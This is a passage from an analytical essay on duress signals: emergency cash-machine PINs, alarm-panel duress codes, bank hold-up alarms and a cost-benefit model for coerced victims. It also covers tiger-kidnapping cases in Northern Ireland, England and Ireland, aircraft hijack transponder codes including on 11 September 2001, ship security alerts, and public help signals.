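For cash machines, c is so small that (1 − c) is practically 1. The Illinois regulator put the rate of cash-machine crime at about one per 3.5 million transactions by the end of the 1990s. Nobody has run an emergency PIN system, so the error rate is unknown and is assumed here to be one mistaken duress entry per 100,000 transactions. That would be the rate if, for example, customers mistyped their PIN once in 100 times and typed its exact reverse in one of every 1,000 of those mistakes.

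In 100 million transactions there would then be 1,000 false alarms and at most 29 real ones. At best, 1 alarm in 36 would be real. "At best" means that every victim uses the code and that every crime at a cash machine is a forced withdrawal, and neither is true. Other assumptions give these results:

| Coerced transactions | Victims who signal | Mistaken signals | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3.5 million | All | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 36 |
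| 1 in 3.5 million | Half | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 71 |
| 1 in 1 million | All | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 3.5 million | All | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 3,500 |
| 1 in 3.5 million | All | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 2 |

The third row uses the higher crime rate from the start of the 1990s. Codes that are easy to enter under threat are often easy to enter by accident, and the fourth row shows what could happen with a system like ATMOnGuard, where customers must press either a normal digit or a duress digit at every withdrawal and the two might be next to each other on the keypad.

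Errors would cause only some of the false alarms. If banks advertised a working emergency PIN, some customers would try it out of curiosity. The rumour that one exists has been circulating for twenty years, so many people would want to see whether it was true.

A duress system can be useful even if few of its alarms are real. One rescue from a kidnapper may justify thirty-five wasted trips. But officers who make those trips come to expect false alarms, and after the first few dozen they will probably drive more slowly and look around less carefully.

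### How quickly the police arrive

Even a real alarm helps only if someone comes in time. According to 2006 Justice Department figures used by the FTC, police responded to reported robberies within five minutes in 26.4% of cases, in six to ten minutes in 38.9%, and in eleven minutes to an hour in 15.5%. A robber at a cash machine needs perhaps a minute or two. Zingher's alarm would also have gone through an alarm company first, which adds a telephone call.

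If 1 alarm in 36 is real and police reach about a quarter of those within five minutes, about 1 alarm in 136 brings an officer quickly to a crime. The true figure would probably be worse, because the 2006 times are for robberies that people reported, and police are likely to treat an automatic alarm with a poor record as less urgent.

The FTC's staff noted that a chance of arrest within five minutes might deter some robbers and persuade others to leave at once instead of staying to hurt the victim, but they could not estimate either effect. They also expected some robbers to adapt by moving to machines without the feature or by waiting until the customer had withdrawn her money. Waiting would make the emergency PIN useless, though the robber would get only what the customer had chosen to withdraw.

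### Duress codes on alarm panels

Unlike the reverse PIN, duress codes on burglar alarms are in use, though people mostly enter them by mistake. The False Alarm Reduction Association (FARA), whose members mainly work in public agencies' false-alarm units, asks alarm companies to offer the codes only to users "who can demonstrate an extreme need" (FARA, 2019).

The alarm panel responds in the same way to the normal code and the duress code, so an employee who enters the duress code by accident believes she has switched off the alarm. She doesn't know to cancel the call to the police, and armed officers come expecting a hostage-taking. They may then find a stranger moving around a dark building.

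FARA's advice to alarm users, *Appropriate Use of Duress, Hold-Up and Panic Alarms* (2024), does not recommend duress alarms for the general public. FARA would reserve them for people with custody of large sums or valuable goods, or with some other extreme need, and expects those users to have special training and frequent drills. The formula above supports this restriction. If coercion were a hundred times as common among jewellers and cash handlers as among cash-machine customers, and the error rate stayed the same, the share of alarms that are real would rise from 1 in 36 to about 3 in 4.

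FARA's manual exempts duress and hold-up alarms from the two verification calls it recommends for burglar alarms. But it also recommends calling the site before dispatch when a signal comes from an emergency button or code, and such a call could alert the intruder. A monitoring company could reduce this risk by agreeing on a second duress word for the call, so that the employee could confirm the alarm while sounding relaxed.

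Manufacturers made the problem worse. On many older panels, a user signalled duress by adding one to the last digit of the normal code, so that 4071 became 4072, and a single mistyped digit could send the police. According to *SIAC*, a Security Sales & Integration article on the views of an alarm-industry coalition, the industry removed this "one-plus" feature from its panels, and the coalition still urges dealers not to use it on panels that still have it.

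The replacement rule is in a voluntary American standard known as CP-01. The public review draft, the Security Industry Association's *Security System Standard* (2019), requires panels that offer a duress code to leave the factory with the feature switched off, and recommends keeping it off after installation. If someone switches it on, the duress code must be unique, and the panel may not derive it from a user's normal code.

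This rules out "one-plus", and would also rule out a reversed PIN and an extra digit if cash machines came under the standard. It excludes Clark and Hengartner's suggestion of swapping the last two digits too. That swap holds up well against a burglar who has both codes, but the Hamilton Police Service's *Duress-Type Alarms False Alarm Prevention Tips*, a 2023 leaflet from a Canadian force, reports that users in ordinary offices often mix up the order of their digits and send a silent alarm, and that many don't know the feature is on. The police recommend a separate code for the rare customers who need one.

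A separate duress code doesn't reduce secrecy, because a burglar who hears 4071 and 8356 still can't tell which is the duress code. But the employee has to remember a second number that she may never have used, and the Hamilton leaflet says that people under duress often forget how to activate the feature. The police and the alarm industry have in effect chosen to miss some real signals rather than answer so many false ones. That seems right for homes, since ordinary householders rarely have to switch off an alarm under duress, but it is less clearly right for a shop that opens early with one employee and a full safe.

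CP-01 keeps a duress alarm secret after someone sends it. After most alarms, the panel must show the user that an alarm has occurred when she switches the system off. The draft exempts duress alarms because the display would reveal to the intruder that the user had sent one.

Some local governments have turned the voluntary standard into law. Montgomery County, Maryland's *Alarm System Installation Standards* require new installations to use panels listed under CP-01. FARA wants every municipality to do the same, but it asks owners to replace older panels only if they have a history of false alarms, so the old codes will disappear slowly. Police in Hamilton were still dealing with many false duress-type alarms every day in 2023, a category that includes panic and hold-up buttons. Cleaners, delivery drivers and people leaving a building in a hurry caused many of them, and some users learned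 what they had done only when the fine arrived.

### Hold-up alarms in banks

Bank employees have a simpler device than a code, a hold-up alarm. It is usually triggered by a hidden button, a floor pedal or a clip that detects when someone removes the banknotes from it. The employee does not have to remember a number or use a keypad in front of the robber.

Staff seem to use these alarms in most robberies. FBI data in The Financial Brand's *Bank Branch Robbery Statistics for 2008* show that 96.2% of the institutions robbed in the first three months of 2008 had an alarm system, and that the alarm went off in 92.7% of cases. In 61 robberies an installed alarm was not activated, and in 13 it was activated but did not work. SecurityInfoWatch reported FBI figures for 2011 that show alarms activated in 89.5% of bank crimes. The security company Pinkerton, also using FBI data, gives 73% of bank robberies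 for 2019 to 2023. This last figure may cover a different mix of crimes, so the drop does not prove that employees have become less willing to press the button.

These rates are much higher than anyone expects from cash-machine customers, probably because bank employees work beside the same button every day and their employer can train them to use it. Most robbers also leave them a chance to reach it. From 2019 to 2023, about 58% of bank robbers used a written note, and only 14% showed or used a firearm.

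The statistics have two serious gaps. They do not separate alarms that tellers set off while the robber was at the counter from those set off after he had left. Only the first kind is a duress signal in the sense used here, and a cautious bank might well train its staff to wait until the robber leaves. The statistics also count only alarms from actual crimes, so they don't show how often tellers press the button by accident. The Hamilton police complain of hold-up buttons placed next to the button that opens the door.

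False alarms probably make up a growing share of hold-up alarms, because bank robberies have become much rarer. Crime and Justice News' *Bank Robberies See Dramatic Decline Over Past Few Decades* gives 9,540 in 1992 and 1,362 in 2023, a fall of 86%. Suppose half of all hold-up alarms in 1992 were real. If the number of accidental alarms had stayed the same and staff had kept pressing the button as often in real robberies, only about one alarm in eight would have been real by 2023. Officers would then have much less reason to believe an alarm, even though the buttons worked as before.

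Robbers took hostages in 0.35% of bank robberies from 2019 to 2023. When they do, an alarm brings the police to a building with captives inside, so an employee has reason to hesitate before pressing the button. The decision is even harder if the robbers are holding her family somewhere else.

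## Why a coerced person may not send the signal

An employee who could reach a silent alarm but leaves it alone may have good reasons. Banks resisted emergency PINs partly because they feared that a signal would endanger the customer, and a bank employee whose family is in a gang's hands has the same fear for people she cannot see. She has to weigh what a signal could gain against what it could cost. Signalling pays when

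p × H > d × J

Here p is the chance that the signal brings help, and H is the harm that the help would prevent. The risk of sending it depends on d, the chance that the coercer discovers the signal, and J, the extra punishment he would then inflict.

The numbers below are invented. Suppose that sending the signal has a 30% chance of bringing help, which would spare the employee 10 units of harm, and a 10% chance of being discovered, which would cause her 50 units. On average, signaling would spare her 3 units of harm and cause her 5, so she should stay silent. The table shows how changes to the signal or the response affect that answer.

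| Situation | Expected gain | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | Stay silent |
| Quieter signal | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 | Signal |
| Better response | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | Signal |
| Responder rings her back, and the coercer notices half the time | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.55 × 50 = 27.5 | Stay silent |

If nothing else changes, she should signal once the chance of discovery falls below 6% or the chance of help rises above 50%. The last row shows that a careless response can do far more damage than a clumsy signal.

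In practice she has to guess all four numbers, and most of what she knows comes from the coercer. He can raise her estimate of d by claiming to have a friend in the police, even if he has none. H includes only harm to her and the people she cares about. If she expects the gang to free her family as soon as it has the cash, H might be 1 instead of 10, and she should stay silent unless the risk of discovery is below 0.6%. A bank that adds the stolen millions to H can conclude from the same facts that she should send the signal.

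### Northern Bank, Belfast, 2004

On the evening of 19 December 2004, men dressed as police officers came to the home of Kevin McMullan, an assistant manager at Northern Bank's cash centre in Belfast. They told him a relative had been in a road accident, then put a gun to his head once inside. The Irish Times' *Northern Bank official tells of threats to kill wife* reports his evidence that they threatened to shoot his wife if the robbery went wrong in any way. The gang also took hostage the family of his junior colleague, Chris Ward, and brought Ward to McMullan's house. Together the two men held the keys to the vault.

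The bank's staff had received anti-kidnapping training only weeks earlier, according to the Irish Examiner's *Staff had 'anti-kidnapping training' before £26.5m raid*. The bank had also put alarms and panic buttons in the homes of some key holders. In The Irish Times' *Gang in £26.5m robbery 'very cold', says witness*, McMullan says he had buttons in his kitchen and bedroom, but the gang seized him in the living room. He also had an intercom at the front door and admitted that he should have used it, but he had believed a police officer was outside.

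The bank expected staff in this position to ring a confidential helpline. Ward knew about it but said in interviews that anyone who rang it could be sure "your family were gone", according to The Irish Times' *Northern Bank man tells of ordeal*. The gang had told both men that their families would die if they raised any alarm, Pogatchnik reported for the Associated Press.

At noon on Monday, McMullan and Ward went to work as usual. No robber entered the bank, so they spent several hours among colleagues and were physically able to speak. But the gang had given them mobile phones and ordered them to call in every hour. At about six o'clock, Ward walked out with more than £1 million in a bag and gave it to a man in the street. Police thought this might have been a rehearsal to check whether anyone had told them, according to The Independent's *Bank robbers posed as police to fool families*.

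If it was, the gang was risking a small part of the money to test for a signal. If officers had rushed in to arrest the man with the bag, they would have revealed that somebody had called them, while the gang still held the hostages. A good response would have been only to watch him, but Ward and McMullan could not know whether the police would be so patient. The police did try to reassure victims about this. *Gang escapes with £6m after family's 'tiger kidnap' ordeal* (McKittrick, 2009) quotes advice on the Northern Ireland police website that officers would not arrive at a victim's house "with lights and horns blazing".

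After the rehearsal, the two men carried boxes containing £26.5 million in cash out to the gang's van. The gang left Kyran McMullan in a forest, where she lay face down expecting to be shot, according to her testimony reported in The Irish Times' *Hostage thought she would die, court told*. She reached a house late on Monday night and raised the alarm herself, and both families survived.

Ward's account needs some caution, because prosecutors later charged him with the robbery and with falsely imprisoning the McMullans. They alleged that he had told the gang who would have the keys. He had written that day's rota, but his barrister said it hung on a door where 35 or 40 staff, cleaners and security guards could see it. The barrister also claimed that a panic button at the bank was not connected, according to The Irish Times' *Northern Bank had security failures, trial told*. In October 2008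 the prosecution offered no further evidence and the judge found Ward not guilty, as The Irish Times' *Trial for £26.5m robbery collapses* reports. The bank had already sacked him, according to Slugger O'Toole's *Northern Bank robbery trial collapses* (2008).

McMullan's account supports Ward's explanation for the silence. He described similar threats and didn't raise the alarm either. McMullan was the main prosecution witness, nobody charged him, and the judge said that he and his wife deserved the public's gratitude. A disconnected button in the building would not explain the silence, since both men had telephones.

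### Securitas, Tonbridge, 2006

The gang that robbed the Securitas cash depot in Tonbridge, Kent, kept the operator under much closer guard. On 21 February 2006, men posing as police officers stopped the depot's manager, Colin Dixon, on his way home. They tied him up, taped his eyes and told him they also had his wife and young child. When he asked how he could believe them, they brought his wife to the van so he could recognise her voice, according to a report of his evidence by the local news outlet KentOnline.

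Dixon entered the depot with a robber dressed as a policeman. Gary Barclay, in the control room, let them in. He had worked there for four months and assumed something had happened elsewhere on the site. When he saw the gun, he thought of his own safety and remembered a poster warning staff not to be heroes, as KentOnline's *Securitas depot worker* (2007) reports.

The depot had alarms, but Dixon tried to keep his staff from using them. He told the man at the gate to cooperate because the gang had Dixon's wife and child, and he told the others to move away from the wall where the alarms were. KentOnline reports that he feared someone would set one off and panic the robbers. In the comparison, setting off an alarm with armed men already inside made d close to certain, and the police would have arrived too late to prevent the first shots.

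A covert duress word at the gate would have warned Barclay before he opened it. But he would then have had to choose between letting the gang in and refusing, while the robbers held Dixon's family somewhere outside. The code would have been useful only if the response to it was to let the robbers in and call the police to wait at a distance.

The robbery lasted 66 minutes. The gang took almost £53 million and left another £154 million because the lorry was full, according to KentOnline's *Securitas raiders 'left £154m behind at depot'*. It locked the staff and the Dixon family in cages. They survived, but Dixon told the court he felt guilty for stopping his car, and Barclay felt guilty for letting the robbers in. Kent Police said in February 2026 that more than £30 million was still missing.

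A defence barrister also suggested that Dixon had faked his abduction and helped to plan the raid. The prosecution replied that a gang with the manager on its side would have had no need to seize his wife and child, and that one of the defendants had secretly filmed the family's home three weeks earlier. KentOnline's *Depot manager 'was not inside man' in £53m heist* adds that the prosecution had charged the kidnapping of Dixon separately from that of his family, so that jurors who doubted him could still convict on the second charge. The jury convicted Ermir Hysenaj, whom prosecutors had named as the real inside man.

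### Bank of Ireland, Dublin, 2009

Shane Travers, a 24-year-old employee at Bank of Ireland's cash centre in Dublin, seems to have told his colleagues what was happening. On the night of 26 February 2009, an armed gang held him at his girlfriend's home with her, her mother and her five-year-old nephew. In the morning the gang drove the other three away and sent him to work with four laundry bags. He arrived at seven and drove off a quarter of an hour later with €7.6 million.

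Irish banks had agreed with the Garda, the national police force, to report such a robbery before any money left the building. At least two other men were at the cash centre, and The Irish Times' *Families of bank staff are increasing target for raiders* reports that Travers was believed to have explained his situation to them. The bank's designated person rang the police more than ten minutes after he left, when he was almost at the railway station where he handed over the cash. In McKittrick's report, however, nobody seems to have challenged Travers, and he alerted the police himself ten minutes after the handover.

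If the Irish Times account is right, the operator told his colleagues in plain words and they understood immediately. The failure came afterwards, when people who were in no danger delayed calling the police. They may have made the same comparison on behalf of the hostages. The Irish justice minister, Dermot Ahern, complained that an earlier call would have allowed the police to mount an operation. It might still have achieved little, because the gang phoned Travers with the destination for the money only after he had left, so his colleagues couldn't have passed it on.

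The hostages freed themselves from an abandoned van that morning without serious physical injury. Travers did not return to work. In January 2010 the police questioned him for 48 hours and released him without charge, and a newspaper ran an article that he took as an accusation. The newspaper later accepted that he was a "wholly innocent victim" and agreed to pay damages, according to The Irish Times' *Sunday World agrees to pay damages to bank worker in defamation case*. He sued the bank too, claiming it had tried to make him a scapegoat, as the Irish Examiner's *Bank official sues over tiger kidnap* reports. His former girlfriend also sued the bank, claiming the kidnapping had left her with post-traumatic stress disorder.

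Other Irish banks had trouble with the same rule. When a gang held the mother and sisters of a National Irish Bank employee, his managers gave him about €270,000 to deliver and didn't inform the police, who learned of the kidnapping 14 hours after it began. Senior officers told The Irish Times that this had wrecked their chances of catching the gang (*Garda anger at bank's ransom payment*). The Irish Examiner's *Ahern 'concerned' over delay in notifying gardaí about tiger raid* reports that in a later raid on Bank of Ireland, in 2009, officials apparently waited more than two hours to notify the police. The rule therefore did not ensure that managers would call the police, even when they were not being held at gunpoint.

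These cases are a poor sample of what happens when people signal. The three large robberies became famous because the gangs got away with the money, while raids that the police stopped attracted less attention. The Irish Times' *Ahern seeks tiger robbery report* cites a Garda source who said that officers had foiled several raids and arrested gang members when banks followed the agreed procedure. The source gave no figures and was defending the procedure, but the claim is a reason not to conclude from Belfast, Tonbridge and Dublin that silence is always safer.

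### The postmistress who made the call

In September 2014, Susan Lawlor, who ran a post office in Dublin, heard screaming in her house before two men burst into her bedroom. She had just enough time to follow the rules by ringing a hotline that An Post, the Irish postal service, had set up for such raids, and to slide the phone under the bed covers. One of the men asked whether she had made a call. She denied it and handed him the phone.

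The men tied up Lawlor, her adult daughter and an Italian student and drove them away in her car, where her phone rang in her handbag. The Journal's *Postmistress left traces of her DNA in car during tiger raid* reports her evidence that one man kept saying he would shoot her if she had made the call, although her daughter suggested it was only a neighbour. A third man later got into the car and said he had heard she had made a call. When she explained the post office safe was on a timer, the first man beat her. Lawlor pulled out a hair and spat on the car seat so that the police would find her DNA if she died. The gang still emptied the safe.

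Lawlor sued An Post. Her barrister told the court that one of its security officers had rung her back and that the robbers had become much more violent as a result, according to The Irish Times' *Postmistress sues An Post alleging flawed response to tiger kidnapping* (2024). She alleged that the officer called to check whether her alarm was valid. An Post denied all the claims and argued that she was an independent contractor, not an employee. The Roscommon Herald's *Postmistress who was victim of tiger kidnapping settles court action* reports that the two sides settled on confidential terms, so no court decided whether the call-back had broken An Post's own procedure.

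Lawlor's sworn account that the phone rang in front of the raiders is good evidence of the danger in the last row of the table. Her original signal got past the man who questioned her, but if the call came from An Post, the organisation she had trusted to respond covertly gave her away. Anyone verifying an alarm needs to do so without contacting the operator, for instance by sending someone to look at the house from a distance.

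### When a state threatens relatives abroad

An employee whose parents are under threat from a foreign government can often speak freely at work, so she seldom needs a hidden channel. She may still prefer to stay silent, because her employer can do little for her parents and because reporting can harm her even if the government never finds out.

The comparison therefore needs another term, c, for what the report itself costs her:

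p × H > d × J + c

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she sees a 10% chance that her employer can prevent 10 units of harm, a 1% chance that the state discovers her report and inflicts 50 units, and 4 units of damage to her career. Her expected gain from reporting is 1 and her expected loss is 4.5, so she stays silent. Even a perfectly secret channel, which reduces d to zero, leaves her with a loss of 4. If her employer could reduce the career damage to 0.25, for example by guaranteeing her pay and position, the loss would fall to 0.75 and she would report.

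An employee who reports such a threat may harm her career, because she has told her employer that a foreign government can put pressure on her. The employer may take her off sensitive work, and a government may reconsider her security clearance. These precautions are reasonable from the employer's side, but she will feel punished for being honest. She also has reason to doubt that everyone will believe her, because people accused Ward, Dixon and Travers of helping their own kidnappers.

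An early report would protect her better than silence if the state's demands later came to light. Ward and Travers came under suspicion after the money had gone, with no record of having warned anyone in authority. An employee who reports the first threatening message shows good faith before she hands over anything. An employer that wants such reports should explain this when it hires people, because an employee under threat may think only of the job she could lose next week.

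The state may also learn of the report from how the employer responds. If she loses access to a system the day after her parents receive a visit, whoever sent the visitor may guess why. Freedom House's account of states that watch exiles' social media and private messages suggests that some would notice smaller changes too. Employers could make the change look routine, perhaps by moving several people at once or waiting for a planned reorganisation, but waiting leaves her access open to misuse.

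Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how many employees under this kind of pressure tell their employers, and counting reports would not produce one. A company that receives two reports a year might have two such employees or twenty. Employees who comply without telling anyone are discovered only if investigators catch them, and those who quietly refuse may never be discovered. A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence that an organisation is safe.

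### Whether a seldom-used signal deters

The case for having duress signals anyway is deterrence, since a gang can't know which employee will use one. Ahern argued in the Dáil, the lower house of the Irish parliament, that the country would stop these kidnappings only by making them unsuccessful, which would protect other employees from future ones (Oireachtas, 2009).

The benefit he described goes mostly to employees whom no gang has yet chosen, while the employee who signals bears the risk to her own family. Jerry Buttimer, an opposition senator, made the objection more bluntly, saying that Ahern himself would not follow the procedure with a gun to his head and to those of his children, The Irish Times reports.

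A rarely used signal also adds little to a gang's risk of arrest. If one victim in ten signals and three signals in ten lead to an arrest, the added risk is 3% per raid. A gang that believes half of all victims signal would put it at 15%. Publicity can therefore deter robbers even when few people use the signal, but it can also make them harsher. The hourly calls and the possible rehearsal in Belfast show that the gang took a secret alarm seriously and went ahead with more precautions, each of which makes signalling more dangerous for the next victim.

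Ireland recorded too few tiger kidnappings to show whether deterrence worked. Police counted one in 2005, two in 2006, three in 2007, one in 2008 and six in 2009 (Oireachtas, 2010). The rise in 2009 fits the police's warning that a successful raid invites imitators. Late that year the banks agreed to limit how much cash staff could reach. Two more kidnappings followed by the middle of May 2010, a rate of five or six a year, so the new measures did not obviously reduce kidnappings right away. With numbers this small, chance variation over a year or two would hide any effect.

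Limiting access to cash may deter gangs more reliably than a signal, because it reduces what they can gain without asking a frightened person to take a risk. The Irish Times' *'Tiger' kidnapping measures agreed* reports that the banks also hoped it would help staff follow the procedure. It can still be dangerous, as Lawlor was beaten when she told her captors about the timer on the safe. Criminals also adapt. Irish gangs turned from robbing branches to robbing cash vans when the branches became harder targets, and then to kidnapping families when the vans became harder targets too.

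### People who would never report openly

Some people who would refuse to make an open report might send a covert signal. Bank tellers' frequent use of hold-up buttons fits this idea. The best example from a kidnapping is Lawlor, who used the hotline in the few seconds before the men reached her and could not have called openly afterwards. But neither example shows that a secret code would change the mind of someone who has already decided to stay silent to protect her family. McMullan and Ward had hours in which they could have rung a confidential line, but fear of what would follow stopped them.

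A code could still remove part of the burden of reporting for an employee under pressure from a state. She might find it easier to choose an agreed option on a routine form than to accuse a government in a meeting and answer questions about her parents. She could also truthfully tell the people threatening her that she had not spoken to anyone. This is plausible, but the robberies can't be used to test it, because the people in them feared losing their families within hours. The signal would also have to lead to something other than an immediate interview with the security department, or it would only postpone the conversation she was trying to avoid.

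## How often duress signals have been used

No organisation counts duress signals across fields, and few count them within their own. The evidence comes from official inquiries, police and airline statements, prisoners' memoirs and press reports. Aviation has the best public record because air traffic control records radar and radio traffic and investigators publish their findings.

### The hijack code

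An airliner carries a transponder that answers radar with a four-digit code, which pilots can change to report trouble. The security-testing company Pen Test Partners lists three emergency codes: 7500 for a hijacking, 7600 for lost communications and 7700 for a general emergency.

The pilots' forum thread *Squawk 7500* traces the hijack code to a rule adopted in December 1975 that applied from August 1976. One contributor recalls the day Britain changed its own hijack code from 3100 to 7500. He gave 3100 to the first flight he handled that day, from Humberside to Amsterdam. Controllers in Amsterdam apparently still took it to mean a hijacking and cleared the aircraft to land ahead of other traffic. The pilot telephoned some hours later to ask why he had been given it. Changing a duress code is dangerous unless everyone who checks for it switches at the same time.

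Controllers need to check whether a 7500 transponder code is a mistake without alerting a hijacker who may be listening. Under the Civil Aviation Authority of Singapore's *ENR 1.13 Unlawful Interference* (2026), the controller asks the pilot to confirm his code. The pilot either confirms it or says nothing, and the controller takes silence to mean that the code was deliberate. American controllers follow a similar rule, and avoid mentioning the hijacking afterwards unless the crew does. This is much safer than ringing a hostage's mobile phone, because the question sounds routine and a pilot under threat can answer it by staying silent.

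The rule can cause a false alarm when a pilot's radio has failed. He should set 7600, which differs from the hijack code, 7500, by one digit. If he sets 7500 by mistake, he cannot answer the controller's question, and the controller takes his silence as confirmation of a hijacking. Something like this may have happened at JFK airport in New York in June 2018, when a JetBlue flight sent a hijack alert by mistake. Press reports at the time mentioned a radio fault, and a Fox News headline preserved in a forum thread, *Squawk'n 7500 on Jet Blue @ JFK*, described a "huge scare".

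### 11 September 2001

In 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, based its procedures on the assumption that the pilot of a hijacked aircraft would tell controllers by radio or by setting the transponder to code 7500. The 9/11 Commission's *We Have Some Planes*, the opening chapter of the official American report on the attacks, follows the four hijacked flights in detail and records no use of 7500. The hijackers turned off the transponders on three of the aircraft. On the fourth, United 175, the code changed twice within a minute at 8:47, shortly after the hijackers attacked.

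Nobody noticed the change in United 175's transponder code for about four minutes. According to the staff statement read at the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004), the controller responsible for the flight was also searching for American 11, which had already crashed. After noticing the change, the controller asked the crew to return to the proper code. A pilot is unlikely to have been trying to set 7500, since a flight attendant reported that both pilots were dead. *The Ghosts of 9-11, the transponder story*, a blog post by a member of the Commission's staff, attributes the change to the hijackers, though nobody knows how much of it they planned.

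The crews probably had very little time. American 11's crew acknowledged one instruction but did not answer the next, sixteen seconds later. On United 93, the captain or first officer shouted "Mayday" over the radio during a struggle in the cockpit, and 35 seconds later one of them was shouting at somebody to get out. They had no reason to hide the message, and speaking was quicker than using the transponder. *Special Section*, a collection of the day's recordings published by the Rutgers Law Review, includes the controller asking the pilot to confirm a hijacking, but there was no response.

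A hijack code helps a crew that is alive and flying under a hijacker's orders. The FAA's procedures were written for hijackers who would need the pilots, but the September 11 hijackers had brought their own. The first clear reports came from the cabin. Betty Ong, a flight attendant on American 11, called an airline reservations office about five minutes after the attack began and stayed on the line for about 25 minutes. She had been trained to report a hijacking to the cockpit, but the cockpit wasn't answering. On United 93, at least ten passengers and two crew members passed on information by telephone, and some callers said the hijackers knew about the calls and didn't seem to care.

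A 7500 from American 11 would probably not have saved the North Tower. The controller recognised the hijacking at about 8:25, from the hijackers' voices. The air force heard of it 13 minutes later, and fighters took off 15 minutes after that, at 8:53. If the crew had sent the code at 8:14 and everyone else had worked at the same pace, the fighters would have taken off at about 8:42. They would then have had less than five minutes to cover 153 miles, which would have required a speed of nearly 2,000 miles an hour, faster than an F-15 can fly. Under the procedure, they would also only have followed the aircraft from five miles behind. The code might have helped the other three aircraft more, if their crews had received a warning in time.

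Four flights without a signal are weak evidence about hijackings in general. If crews managed to signal in half of all hijackings, four independent hijackings would all pass without a signal about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). These four were also part of a single plan, so they were not independent.

### Hijack codes before and since

The FAA's *Hijacking Statistics* (1975) sorts attempts since 1961 by whether the hijacker reached his objective, failed to take control, or was captured or died on the way. It does not sort them by how the crew raised the alarm, so it does not show how often crews used duress signals.

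In February 2014 the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome locked the captain out of the cockpit, set the 7500 hijack code himself and flew to Geneva to ask for asylum. A count of 7500 signals from real hijackings would therefore include some that hijackers sent, which were not duress signals.

False alarms are easier to find than real uses. In November 2019 an Air Europa crew at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport set off a hijack alert by mistake, and the military police came. Newshub's *How does a pilot accidentally report a hijacking?* (2019) quotes the airline's apology, which said that nothing had happened and the passengers were waiting to fly. Pen Test Partners suspect a slip at the transponder panel.

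Flightradar24, a public flight-tracking website, once sent its users automatic alerts about emergency codes. After two false hijack alerts, it stopped sending them for 7500, the hijack code, and said that it never knows the reason behind a code. A better reason to stop is that an accomplice on the ground or a hijacker with a phone could receive the alert, so a signal meant for controllers would no longer be covert.

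### Alerts from ships

Ships have had a closer equivalent of the silent office alarm since July 2004, when an amendment to the main treaty on safety at sea began to require a ship security alert system. Passenger ships and tankers were among the first to need one, and other large cargo ships followed. A crew member presses a button on the bridge or at another point on the ship. The system then sends the ship's identity and position ashore without raising an alarm on board or alerting other ships, and it keeps transmitting until somebody resets it.

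A ship's alert goes to an authority that its flag state has chosen. Many ships fly the flags of Panama or Liberia but rarely go near either country, so the first person to read the alert may be an ocean away. That person then has to find a navy or coastguard near the ship, a step that an office alarm does not require.

No worldwide count of these alerts, real or false, seems to be public. The International Maritime Organization, the UN body for shipping, expects some accidental alerts, since its guidance asks a crew that sends a real alert by mistake during a test to tell everyone concerned quickly. Pirate attacks are better documented. The International Maritime Bureau, which collects reports from shipping companies, recorded 445 piracy and robbery incidents in 2010, including 53 hijacked ships, and 116 incidents in 2024. Its totals do not show which crews sent an alert.

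Most alerts are probably false, as they would be with emergency PINs at cash machines. Suppose 50,000 ships carry the system and each sends one accidental alert every 20 years, for a total of 2,500 false alerts a year. If the crews of all 53 ships hijacked in 2010 had sent the signal, about 1 alert in 48 would have come from a hijacked ship. If the ships in all 445 incidents had sent it, about 1 in 7 would have been real. The false-alert rate here is invented, but it would have to be far lower for a duty officer to assume that an alert was real.

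Crews also need a covert alert less often than one would expect from the piracy figures. Pirates usually approach in the open, and a captain who sees them coming can radio for help without hiding the call, so the covert button becomes useful once the pirates are on the bridge.

### Prisoners on camera

In 1966 North Vietnam put Jeremiah Denton, an American naval officer captured the year before, in front of a television camera. He blinked "torture" in Morse code, as though the lights were hurting his eyes. American naval intelligence recognised the word and so had early confirmation that North Vietnam was torturing its prisoners.

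Denton improvised his signal without any prior agreement with naval intelligence, much as the radio agent Lauwers had when he scattered six letters through his wartime messages. Denton had two advantages over Lauwers. He spelled a whole word in Morse, a code his audience already knew, which is hard to dismiss as chance, and his viewers had no stake in believing that he was well. He stayed a prisoner until 1973, but his signal let others discount what prisoners said on film. He also said aloud during the interview that he supported his government, and by his own account his captors punished him for saying so.

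After North Korea seized the intelligence ship USS *Pueblo* in January 1968, several of its crew extended their middle fingers in propaganda photographs and told their guards that this was a Hawaiian good-luck sign. Their commander, Lloyd Bucher, promised in a written confession to "paean" North Korea, trusting his captors to miss the pun on "pee on".

The photographs reached the American press, and in October 1968 *Time* magazine explained what the fingers meant. The North Koreans found out, and in December, shortly before releasing the crew, they beat them severely over a period the men called Hell Week. SOE had similarly told Gilbert Norman's captors about his missing radio check, though by mistake and in private. *Time* could not ask the men whether they wanted their message explained in print, but anyone could have guessed that their captors would read the explanation.

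Nobody knows how many prisoners have tried something similar. These two cases are famous because the signals were on film, somebody understood them, and the men came home to describe them.

### Codewords that everyone knows

Some schemes teach one signal to the public, so victims do not have to arrange one in advance. The Canadian Women's Foundation launched the Signal for Help in April 2020, when lockdowns had shut many people in with violent partners. The person signalling shows a palm to the camera, tucks in the thumb and closes the fingers over it.

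In one well-documented success, in November 2021, a driver in Kentucky saw a 16-year-old girl making the gesture from the car in front, recognised it from TikTok and called the police. Her parents had reported her missing in North Carolina. Officers stopped the car and arrested the man driving it. The case was unusual because the gesture was designed for video calls. The foundation also intended it as a request to get in touch safely, which might or might not mean calling the police, and a stranger in another car has no safe way to ask which the person wants.

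No count of how often the Signal for Help gesture has been used exists, and one would be hard to make. A woman who shows the gesture to her sister and leaves home a month later does not appear in any statistics. Each successful campaign also makes the gesture riskier, because abusive partners can see it on TikTok too.

The British government introduced "Ask for ANI" (Action Needed Immediately) in January 2021, mostly in pharmacies. A customer who asks for Ani is taken to a private room, where staff offer to ring the police or a support service. This avoids much of the difficulty with a public signal, because a coercer who knows the codeword may still let his partner collect a prescription alone. Staff have also had some instruction in how to respond. There is no complete public count of the people who have used the scheme, or of those who asked for Ani and were not understood. It is more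 important to know whether users were safer a year later, but official evaluators would have to follow up with victims to find out, and many would reasonably refuse.

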